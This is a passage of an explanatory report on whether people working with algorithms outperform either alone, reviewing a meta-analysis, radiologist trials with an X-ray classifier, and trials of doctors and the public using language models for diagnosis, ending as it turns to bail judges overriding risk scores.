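*M*₁ is the average performance of people with the AI, *M*₂ is the average of whatever they are compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation of performance across participants. *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate standardised differences. It is slightly below 1, or about 0.98 with 20 people in each group. If people given the score average 72%, the score alone averages 75% and the standard deviation is 13 points, *g* is about −0.23.

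That is also the overall result of the meta-analysis when *M*₂ is the better of the person and the AI:

| Results included | Compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI better than person | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than AI | Person alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
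| Decision tasks | Better of person and AI | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of person and AI | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average in these experiments, people working with an algorithm did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better. By the usual conventions, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small. The loss is fairly robust: it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out single results, experiments or papers in turn.

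The middle rows are more informative than the overall average. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, and when the person was better, adding the AI raised it by nearly as much. A mix of about seven results of the first kind to three of the second would produce an average close to −0.23. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose, and a court or hospital would learn more by finding out whether its own staff or its AI predicts better.

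Performance was significantly worse on decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options, than on creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. Setting bail and diagnosing patients are decision tasks. The gain for creation tasks wasn't clearly different from zero and was estimated from only 34 results.

### Do weaker judges also choose badly?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the algorithm are also better at deciding when to trust it. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Their evidence is the two tasks described earlier, from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. On hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the algorithm alone 73%, and the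 two together 90%.

These figures allow a rough test of how well people chose between their own answer and the algorithm's. Suppose that participants with the algorithm would have been as accurate unaided as the people who worked alone, and that they always gave either their own answer or the algorithm's. Their choice then affected accuracy only when exactly one of the two was right. The percentages don't show how often that happened, but they imply that people chose correctly in between 57% and 78% of such cases for hotel reviews, and between 78% and 100% for birds. If people and the algorithm made their errors independently, the rates are about 60% for hotel reviews and 86% for birds.

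The people who classified birds chose better, as the explanation predicts. If errors were independent, always following the algorithm on hotel reviews would have been right in 69% of those cases, compared with 60% when people chose for themselves.

People's advantage over the algorithm may not be the cause, though. Someone who doubts the label on a picture of a bird can look at the picture again, but a fake review may contain nothing that gives it away. People who were right only 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question did barely better than chance, so they had little knowledge with which to check the algorithm.

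The size of the gap between the two partners also matters. If people had chosen correctly in 65% of the relevant cases in both tasks, and errors were independent, they would have reached 71% on hotel reviews and 82% on birds. That is a loss in one task and a small gain in the other, with the same skill at choosing. The wider the gap, the better people must choose before their overrides pay off. Two tasks can't separate these explanations. (The experiment also had a third task, with satellite images, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't use it in this argument.)

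### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers have often shown people the algorithm's reasons or its confidence to help them decide. In the meta-analysis, neither significantly affected complementarity or augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might put less effort into these features and more into how people and algorithms divide the work. Only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the algorithm in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to show whether this helps.

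Explanations may still help in some settings despite the null results. Those results come mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in task, algorithm and participants, and a feature that helps in some settings and hurts in others can show no average effect. Still, someone considering an override needs to know whether the algorithm's answer is wrong in this case, and an explanation of how the algorithm reached its answer can be plausible even when the answer is wrong.

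### How far the pooled results apply

The results varied widely between experiments. *I*², the share of this variation that chance in sampling participants doesn't explain, was 97.7% for complementarity and 93.8% for augmentation. The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 describes only the average over these experiments, and with this much variation, the result of a new experiment could easily fall well outside it. The type of task and whether the person or the algorithm did better alone explain part of the variation, but much of it remains unexplained.

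A second problem is that the standard deviation in the formula for *g* depends partly on how many cases each participant judges, since an average over few cases is noisier. Some experiments used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. For people who are right 70% of the time, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points over 15 images but only 2 points over 500. If participants didn't differ in skill, the same loss of 2 percentage points would be a *g* of −0.17 in the small experiment and about −1 in the large one, so the pooled figures show the direction of the effect better than its practical size.

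If journals prefer studies in which AI helps people, the published record will exaggerate the help. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this publication bias for augmentation and didn't correct for it, so the true gain over the person alone may be smaller than 0.64. They found no such signs for complementarity, which compares the pair with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment. That comparison may slightly understate how well the pair did, because luck probably raised the higher score a little.

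Most experiments measured average performance, but in bail or radiology a few rare errors may do most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person involved could be worthwhile if the person prevents such errors, even with somewhat lower overall accuracy.

The experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. The few studies that did tell them had better results, though this finding is tentative. It seems to conflict with the Arkes experiment, where feedback did harm, but participants in that experiment could not have learned anything useful from the feedback.

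In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments don't tell participants enough to work out the best response, so a poor result doesn't show that people reason badly. Without knowing whether an algorithm is right 60% or 90% of the time, even an ideal Bayesian reasoner can't know how much weight to give it. They advise researchers to ask for probabilities as well as choices, and to reward participants with a rule such as squared error. This argument is a reason not to call the participants biased, but it doesn't change how their decisions compare with those of the algorithm alone. It may also give little reason to expect better decisions from judges, since a judge who doesn't know how reliable the score is faces the same difficulty.

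All the experiments in the meta-analysis appeared before July 2023, so they provide little evidence about the language models people have used since. Many participants were crowdworkers, who may care less than professionals about getting a case right. The pooled results did not differ significantly by type of participant, which is some reassurance, but comparisons across such varied experiments could easily miss a real difference. Experiments that show a crowdworker and an algorithm the same photograph also can't test how much a professional's private information helps.

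## Radiologists given the predictions of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that estimates from a picture, such as an X-ray, how likely a disease or other finding is. Radiologists also diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans, but they often know things about a patient that the classifier doesn't use. When an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in a lung, for example, the radiologist may know that the patient has a persistent cough, which would make pneumonia more likely and cancer less likely. Radiology is therefore a good place to test whether professionals can combine a score with other information they have.

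Agarwal and colleagues ran such a test with 227 professional radiologists and published their latest analysis in August 2026. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The classifier, CheXpert, gives a probability for each finding on a list. Stanford researchers released it in 2019 after training it on about 224,000 X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists saw its predictions for 50 example patients and read how it had compared with radiologists in earlier tests.

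Radiologists saw the X-ray in all four conditions, which differed in whether they also saw the classifier's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes). In each condition, they gave a probability for every finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

One group of 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, a different 15 in each condition. A second group of 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This washout period was meant to let them forget their earlier answers, and it seems to have worked, because their estimates moved towards the classifier's when its prediction was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The last 35 radiologists read 50 cases first without the classifier's predictions and then with them.

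The experimenters also needed a correct answer for each case. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that exist mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition, which is the selective labels problem again. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital therefore read all 324 cases, with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with this reference diagnosis.

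### A better score and no better diagnoses

The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The classifier's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. (For some narrower findings, such as a collapsed lung, it beat fewer than half of them.) A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions added useful information.

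Showing radiologists the classifier's predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, although the pooled laboratory experiments had found a sizeable gain over people working alone. Without the predictions or the clinical history, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the reference diagnosis by 0.226 on average, counting a finding as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The clinical history reduced this error by 0.009, or 4%. The predictions raised it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so their effect was indistinguishable from zero.

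Seeing the classifier's predictions narrowed the gap between its probabilities and the radiologists' by nearly a fifth. The average effect on accuracy was close to zero because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. When the classifier was nearly sure that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but still less accurate than the classifier alone. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, seeing it made them less accurate than they were unaided.

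Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologist's unaided estimate. The classifier helped when she had been uncertain and hurt when she had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence than the one found by sorting on the classifier's prediction, because sorting by her first answer can itself make her second look worse. A radiologist who happens to say 5% on one day will tend to say something higher on another day, even without a classifier.

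### Measuring the two errors

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers used readings from the 68 who had read the same patients with and without the classifier. Each pair of readings shows a radiologist's assessment without the classifier's prediction and her assessment with it, but not what her assessment with it should have been.

The researchers worked that out from the readings made without the classifier. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the reference diagnosis from the radiologist's own probabilities and the classifier's prediction, which she hadn't seen. Suppose the finding is present in 35% of the cases where her estimate is 50% and the classifier's is 30%. A radiologist who has both figures should then answer 35%, so seeing the classifier's prediction should lower her estimate.

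They also calculated how a radiologist would update her estimate if she treated the prediction as separate evidence. If the usual rate of the finding is 15%, a prediction of 30% would then raise her estimate.

They then fitted the log-odds model described earlier, in which *b* is the weight on the score's evidence and *d* the weight on the person's own. Because a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray varies from day to day, they used other radiologists' readings of each case to correct for that noise. They compared three versions of the model:

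| What the radiologist is assumed to do | *b* | *d* | Conflict with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the prediction as separate evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The last column shows a test statistic that is lower when a model fits better. The first version, which contains both errors, fits much better than the others. The radiologists double counted what they and the classifier had both seen in the X-ray, an error called signal dependence neglect. They also gave the classifier's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own, which is called automation neglect.

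In the example above, a radiologist with these weights would raise her estimate from 50% to 56%, when she should have lowered it to 35%. If she had double counted but given the classifier full weight, she would have raised it to 71%, so her neglect of the classifier limits the harm from double counting here.

The radiologists' estimates moved when they saw the classifier's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it completely. They also did worse with the predictions than without them when the classifier was uncertain. Giving the classifier too little weight, or automation neglect, can't explain this, because it never by itself makes people do worse than they would without the score. To check this more closely, the researchers grouped the readings by how the double-counting update compared with the correct one. The figures are changes in average error when radiologists saw the classifier's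 predictions, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Double-counting update, compared with the correct one | Share of readings | Observed | Predicted by neglect alone | Predicted by both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no larger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Same direction, larger | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

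Neglect alone predicts an improvement in every row. The model with both errors gets the direction right in all three, but it greatly understates the gain in the first row, where neglect alone comes closer. It explains the harm better than the help. (The rows depend partly on the radiologists' unaided answers, so the observed figures may share the problem of day-to-day variation.)

Radiologists revised their assessments downwards, and became more accurate, when the classifier gave a finding a very low probability. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists revise only upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed disease.

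The evidence for automation neglect is less firm than the evidence for double counting. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' probabilities to match how often findings were actually present, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The double-counting version still fitted better than the other two, although all three fitted much worse than without the correction.

Radiologists' misunderstanding of the classifier could also explain some of these results, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that possibility open. In the first group, the classifier's average prediction was about 31%, but the two main findings were present in only about 15% of cases according to the reference diagnosis. If that average covers the same two findings, the classifier's predictions were too high on average. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% at face value would then revise their estimate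 upwards too much, even without double counting anything.

### Which radiologists gain

With the classifier, 48% of the radiologists improved. A hospital that wanted to show predictions only to those who benefit would first need to identify them.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that predicted which of 140 participants would benefit from the classifier's help. They used all 15 findings for which the classifier gave a probability, and measured error on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of the help ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor having used AI tools before predicted who would benefit.

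Unaided skill didn't reliably predict how much a radiologist gained from the predictions either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly 0.36 points of improvement. But a radiologist who does badly on a set of cases through bad luck will probably do better on them the second time, with or without help. When the researchers measured skill and gain on separate cases, the relation was no longer statistically significant. The classifier's errors mattered more, and larger errors made the radiologists' results worse.

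Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and added a measure of self-knowledge, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. Radiologists gained more from the classifier if they had a smaller gap than others of similar accuracy, or were less accurate than others with a similar gap. For a typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation) on either measure, the gain in accuracy differed by roughly half a percentage point or a little more.

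The first result makes sense, because someone who knows how often she is right can better decide when to defer to the classifier. But the result loses statistical significance under two other measures of calibration and among the 140 radiologists whom Martin matched to the earlier study.

By his yes-or-no measure, the classifier raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Even that small gain is hard to interpret because so few of these findings were present. Prevalence figures in the original experiment's appendix imply a rate of only about 6%, so someone who declared all of them absent would have been right about 94% of the time.

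Weaker readers may gain more from AI than stronger readers and still perform worse. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI performed worse than senior clinicians using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. The two groups came from different studies, so other differences between those studies may contribute to the gap.

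### How much depends on the five specialists

The reference diagnosis is expert opinion, so a radiologist who is right when the specialists are wrong counts as mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would probably still benefit from diagnoses closer to the combined view of several experienced specialists, and that the US Food and Drug Administration often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI. They also repeated the analysis with other reference diagnoses.

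Under these alternatives, showing radiologists the classifier's predictions changed their average error by between −0.006 and +0.019. The conclusion that the predictions brought little or no average benefit therefore holds up well, but the 78% figure doesn't. When the other participants' readings served as the reference, the classifier beat only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those readings had used the clinical history. That makes it roughly as accurate as the average radiologist, though this reference may favor the participants, since it consists of their peers' opinions. An ideal reasoner would still benefit from a second opinion of average accuracy, so the errors in updating still need explaining, but it is less clear that radiologists should simply have followed the classifier.

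The measured benefit of clinical history also depends on the reference. The five specialists had seen the history, so reading it would bring a radiologist closer to their answers. The benefit disappeared when the reference came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, and it was larger than in the main analysis when the reference came from participants who had also seen the history. A reference based on more of the relevant facts is probably better, but the experiment can't show how much the history would have helped radiologists find the true disease.

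Another objection is that no patient's care depended on these readings, and radiologists may try harder or be more cautious when a mistake could harm someone. The researchers compared the participants with the radiologists who had read the same X-rays for the patients' treatment. Both groups disagreed with the specialists on the two main findings about 19% of the time. Giving some participants the chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference either. These checks suggest that the participants made a normal effort, but they don't show how radiologists would use a classifier when they might have to defend an override in court.

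### Prostate scans with biopsy results

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight radiologists on prostate MRI scans. They used only patients whose biopsy or surgery had shown whether they had clinically significant cancer, so the correct answers didn't depend on expert opinion. This excluded patients whom doctors never sent for a biopsy, and the remaining cases may be unusual. The researchers trained their own classifier on 1,211 other patients.

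In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed each of 75 patients, then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. At least a month later, they did a second study with 100 patients, half of them from the first. They first saw how accurate they, the classifier and the two together had been, and had to answer a question about the figures. This time, they saw the classifier's answer from the start of each case.

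| Share of patients diagnosed correctly | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 63.2% | not measured |
| Radiologist with classifier | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| Classifier alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote of the eight, without classifier | 68.0% | not measured |
| Majority vote of the eight, with classifier | 73.3% | 75.0% |

In the first study, radiologists did better with the classifier's predictions than without them, but worse than the classifier alone, although the difference between the assisted radiologists and the classifier wasn't statistically significant. Radiologists whose first answer differed from the classifier's changed it only about a fifth of the time. When they kept it, they were right 44% of the time.

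In the second study, the radiologists' overrides were better than chance but still made them less accurate than the classifier alone. They overrode it on about 22 of the 100 patients and were right 35% of the time, or on about 8 patients, and wrong on about 14. Those overrides account for the whole gap of about 6 patients between them and the classifier. If they had chosen 22 patients to override at random, they would have been right on only about 5, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes.

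Learning their own results didn't make the radiologists noticeably more accurate with the classifier. On the 50 patients common to both studies, they were right 65.7% of the time with the classifier in the first study and 64.7% in the second. But the second study changed both the feedback and the timing of the classifier's answer, so it can't separate their effects.

In the first study, the majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists was correct for 55 patients and the classifier for 52, perhaps because the radiologists' separate mistakes partly cancelled out. This is the most encouraging result, but it didn't recur in the second study. Chen and colleagues also ran their statistical tests as if they had a sample of 400, though the classifier's accuracy rests on only 75 patients in one study and 100 in the other. Their results are probably less certain than the published significance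 levels suggest.

Medical experts sometimes outperform the algorithm they use. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), pathologists graded how aggressive prostate cancers looked under the microscope. With AI help, their median performance was better than their unaided performance and the AI's. The AI graded the whole biopsy and also marked its assessment of individual glands on the image. The pathologists may have done better because they could check its work gland by gland, which a single probability for a chest X-ray doesn't allow. The study didn't test this explanation.

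### Newer classifiers and routine use

CheXpert is now seven years old. A more accurate classifier would make correct overrides rarer, but radiologists might also override it less. The prostate study used a different type of classifier and a more reliable standard for the correct diagnosis, and still found that radiologists overrode the classifier too often. But its classifier was only about six percentage points more accurate than the radiologists in the first study, so it is weak evidence of how radiologists would treat a classifier far more accurate than they are.

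Experience may also change how much radiologists rely on a classifier. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists, who read more than 100,000 scans, as their hospital system introduced a commercial program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the program flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Individual radiologists again differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

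An experiment lasting a few sessions would miss a change like that. The lower rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the program, or that they were checking its output less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is consistent with either explanation.

Radiologists may have been wrong in many of the cases where they overrode the program by diagnosing a clot it had not found. The one hint in the records is that 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days of these diagnoses showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the program. But treatment could have dissolved some of the clots by then, and patients who had a second scan may differ from those who didn't.

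## Doctors and patients using language models for diagnosis

A radiologist gets an image classifier's probability without having to ask for it, but a doctor who consults a language model such as ChatGPT has to describe the patient, decide what to ask and choose which parts of the answer to use. Information can get lost at each step, even if the model would have made the right diagnosis from the full record.

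"The algorithm alone" is also harder to define for a language model, because its answer depends on what someone types, while a risk score has one value for each defendant. In the trials below that tested a model alone, researchers gave it the complete written case and prepared instructions. Some of its advantage over the doctors who used it may therefore come from the researchers asking better questions than the doctors did.

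### Good advice that doctors left out

In the latest version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues report a trial from April 2026 with 101 general physicians in the United States. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients. For two patients, the doctors could use internet search and medical references but no AI; for another two, they had a chat window to GPT-5.4; and for the last two, they could use any tool. The cases came from messages in which primary care doctors had asked specialists at Stanford for advice, with details changed to protect the patients.

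For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, had rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. An automated grader compared the plans with these ratings and gave each plan a score called F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the plan's actions that the experts considered appropriate, and *R* is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Actions with more serious consequences count for more in both. A plan that contains only appropriate actions but leaves out half of them has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, and scores 0.67. If the doctor then adds actions that raise *R* to 0.8, but a few are inappropriate and lower *P* to 0.9, the score still rises to 0.85.

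Doctors scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional references, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. The chat transcripts show that much of GPT-5.4's value was lost because doctors often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, so if they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have outscored both what they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers to them.

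Doctors who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. Some doctors with access to AI never used it. Those who did had a larger advantage than the comparison by assigned group shows, but they chose to use it, so their skill or the difficulty of the case may explain part of the difference.

The scoring probably makes the doctors look worse than they were. It rewards completeness, and many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a busy doctor may take for granted or leave to someone else. The grader also often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. However, the instructions had asked for a complete plan. The AI systems left out actions too. Wu and colleagues estimate that following the systems' advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly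 through omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

### The GPT-4 trial that started the debate

The best-known result of this kind is from late 2023, when Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use conventional references. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

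The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Its estimated lead over the doctors without it was 16 points, but the interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because the researchers had run it only three times on the same six cases.

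The final diagnosis earned at most two points per case, and the rest came from the supporting answers. This scoring may favour a program that can fill in every box in seconds over a doctor with about nine minutes per case. Goh and colleagues had also refined their prompt over several attempts, but the doctors were given no training in prompting. The researchers suggest better prompting might close some of the gap. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial never tested why doctors failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

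Assistance helped more in two other early trials. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) found that a Google model helped general clinicians list conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Goh and colleagues cite it as another study in which the model alone outperformed the clinicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors from across the United States answered open-ended questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional references. Access to GPT-4 thus clearly helped doctors with management questions but not with diagnosis.

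### What patients tell a chatbot, and what they take from it

Members of the public have a harder task than doctors, because they may not know which symptoms matter or whether an answer makes sense. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They said what care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

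The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when researchers gave them the full scenarios. In conversations with participants, a relevant condition came up 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants named one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The rate fell more between the conversation and the final answer than between the full scenario and the conversation.

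Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important facts, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. But the models also made mistakes that the users did not cause. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

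Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so the models didn't even provide augmentation for this task.

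The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the practical loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so participants could have roughly doubled their score by copying every condition the model mentioned. The choice of care better indicates what would happen to a patient. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users wasn't statistically significant.

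The researchers collected these data in 2024, and a newer model might ask more questions before answering. But developers can't easily check this by having another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and the simulated patients' results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

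### Planted errors

Doctors can also trust a model too much. To measure this, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors could consult or ignore (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

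Doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors were still right about 62% of the time in those cases, so they caught many of the errors but far from all.

This trial shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that the doctors relied on the model more than its accuracy warranted. Even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would sometimes make a mistake by following a usually reliable adviser. The doctors couldn't have known that someone had tampered with half of the cases, and they had little reason to expect so many errors. Both groups also had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, or how either group compared with ChatGPT-4o alone.

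In a trial reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded how 46 doctors responded to right and wrong advice on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering, each doctor saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages for its conclusions. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

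The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so this is another case of augmentation without complementarity. The counts also show how the doctors handled the cases in which only one of the two was right:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor's first answer wrong | 121 | 50 |
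| Doctor switched to the right answer | 93 | 17 |
| CORA wrong, doctor's first answer right | 23 | 25 |
| Doctor kept the right answer | 8 | 23 |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the cases in which a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of these 23 cases, compared with only 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. A passage about the right disease can look like evidence for a conclusion it doesn't establish.

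But the doctors made more errors by refusing good advice than by accepting bad advice. They switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times, and 61 times they kept a wrong answer when CORA was right. Even when no citation seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 cases in the table, so the doctors would have done better to follow it in those cases too. They were sensible to reject CORA more readily when its evidence looked weak, but they rejected it too often.

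The role of the citations is uncertain because nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to say that a passage supported it. Some of the improvement may also have come from doctors thinking about the question a second time. The questions came from a set for which CORA had rated the relevant text it found as sufficient, so it might be less accurate on the questions that come up in an ordinary working day.

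### Advice during a spoken consultation

Some systems make suggestions during a consultation without the doctor having to type a question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In about half of the consultations, the system transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors still decided what to ask, but didn't have to describe the case to the system.

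Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the figures were 57% and 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, so the gain over normal practice may be smaller. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

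The researchers also ran the assistant in the background during the other consultations, without showing its suggestions to the doctor. This gives a baseline that most studies of automation bias lack. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them submitted a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Hard cases can mislead doctors and software in the same way. The 17-point difference suggests some overreliance, though it wasn't statistically significant.

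This trial had no arm in which the assistant made the diagnosis alone, so it can't show whether the doctors did worse than the assistant would have.

### What written cases leave out

Nearly all these trials used written cases, which probably favour the model alone because a clinician has already examined the patient, asked the questions and selected the facts worth writing down. This is one of the reasons Goh and colleagues warn that their result doesn't justify diagnosis without a doctor. The doctor in such a trial also has no information that the model lacks, whereas in a real consultation she might notice that the patient is short of breath or seems afraid to answer a question in front of his wife.

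Tidied-up test cases may also hide the models' weaknesses. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the right advice, such as an irrelevant past illness, every model they tested did worse.

However, doctors' greatest advantage may not be in gathering facts. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients itself, in 149 simulated cases. When AMIE was given transcripts of the doctors' interviews, its diagnoses were about as good as those from its own interviews, and better than the doctors' in both cases. The doctors had apparently obtained the facts they needed but used them less well than AMIE did, like the pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study. This result comes from an automated evaluation, and a typed interview leaves out the physical examination.

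*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a language model tool used with real patients at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda had seen some improvements in care after clinicians received feedback from an earlier version, but it needed a tool that would give feedback at key decisions without wearing staff out with constant alerts. Such a design could help with the problem in the Wu trial, where some doctors never opened the chat window. But a clinic can't easily let a model treat some patients alone for comparison, so improvements in care there can show only augmentation, meaning that clinicians do better with the model than without it.

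## Bail judges who override a risk score

Researchers can use bail court records to estimate how an algorithm alone would have done on the same real cases, which they can rarely do with a clinic's records. The law also narrows a bail judge's aim. She may not weigh guilt or punishment, and is supposed to release most people while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The court records whether each person she releases commits misconduct. If she pursues the legal aim, researchers can use her overrides to test how well she predicts misconduct.

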